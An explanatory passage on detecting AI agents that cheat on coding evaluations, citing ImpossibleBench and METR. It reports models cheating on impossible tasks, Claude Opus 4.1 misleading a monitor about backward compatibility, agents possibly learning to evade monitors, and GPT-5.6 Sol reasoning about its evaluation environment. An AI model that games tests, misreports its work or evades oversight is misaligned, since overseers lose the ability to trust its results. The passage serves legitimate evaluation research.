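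A language model that looks for cheating is another, imperfect measure. In ImpossibleBench, such monitors caught 86–89% of cheating on the short programming problems but only 42–65% on the SWE-bench tasks. In one case, the monitor accepted Claude Opus 4.1's claim that its code preserved backward compatibility, even though the code contradicted the task. Training an agent against a monitor could also teach it to produce more convincing explanations. METR therefore considers it good practice that OpenAI does not train against the model's written reasoning. METR also warns that if future models appear to misbehave much less, they may have learned to avoid detection.

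A two-sided bound is most useful when the designer knows what an honest agent can achieve. Impossible tasks set an unusually clear upper limit, because an honest agent should pass none of them. Suppose a designer hides 20 impossible tasks among 180 ordinary ones. An agent that cheats on 54% of impossible tasks, independently each time, will pass about 11 of the 20, and its chance of passing none is less than one in a million. If it cheats on only 9%, its chance of passing none rises to about 15%, so the designer would need more impossible tasks to detect the cheating reliably.

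The limit must apply to the impossible tasks separately, because a band on the overall pass rate would miss the cheating. If the agent also passes 75% of the ordinary tasks, its overall pass rate is about 73%, well below the 90% that an honest agent could reach by solving every ordinary task. The method also relies on the agent not recognising the impossible tasks, and METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about its evaluation environment.
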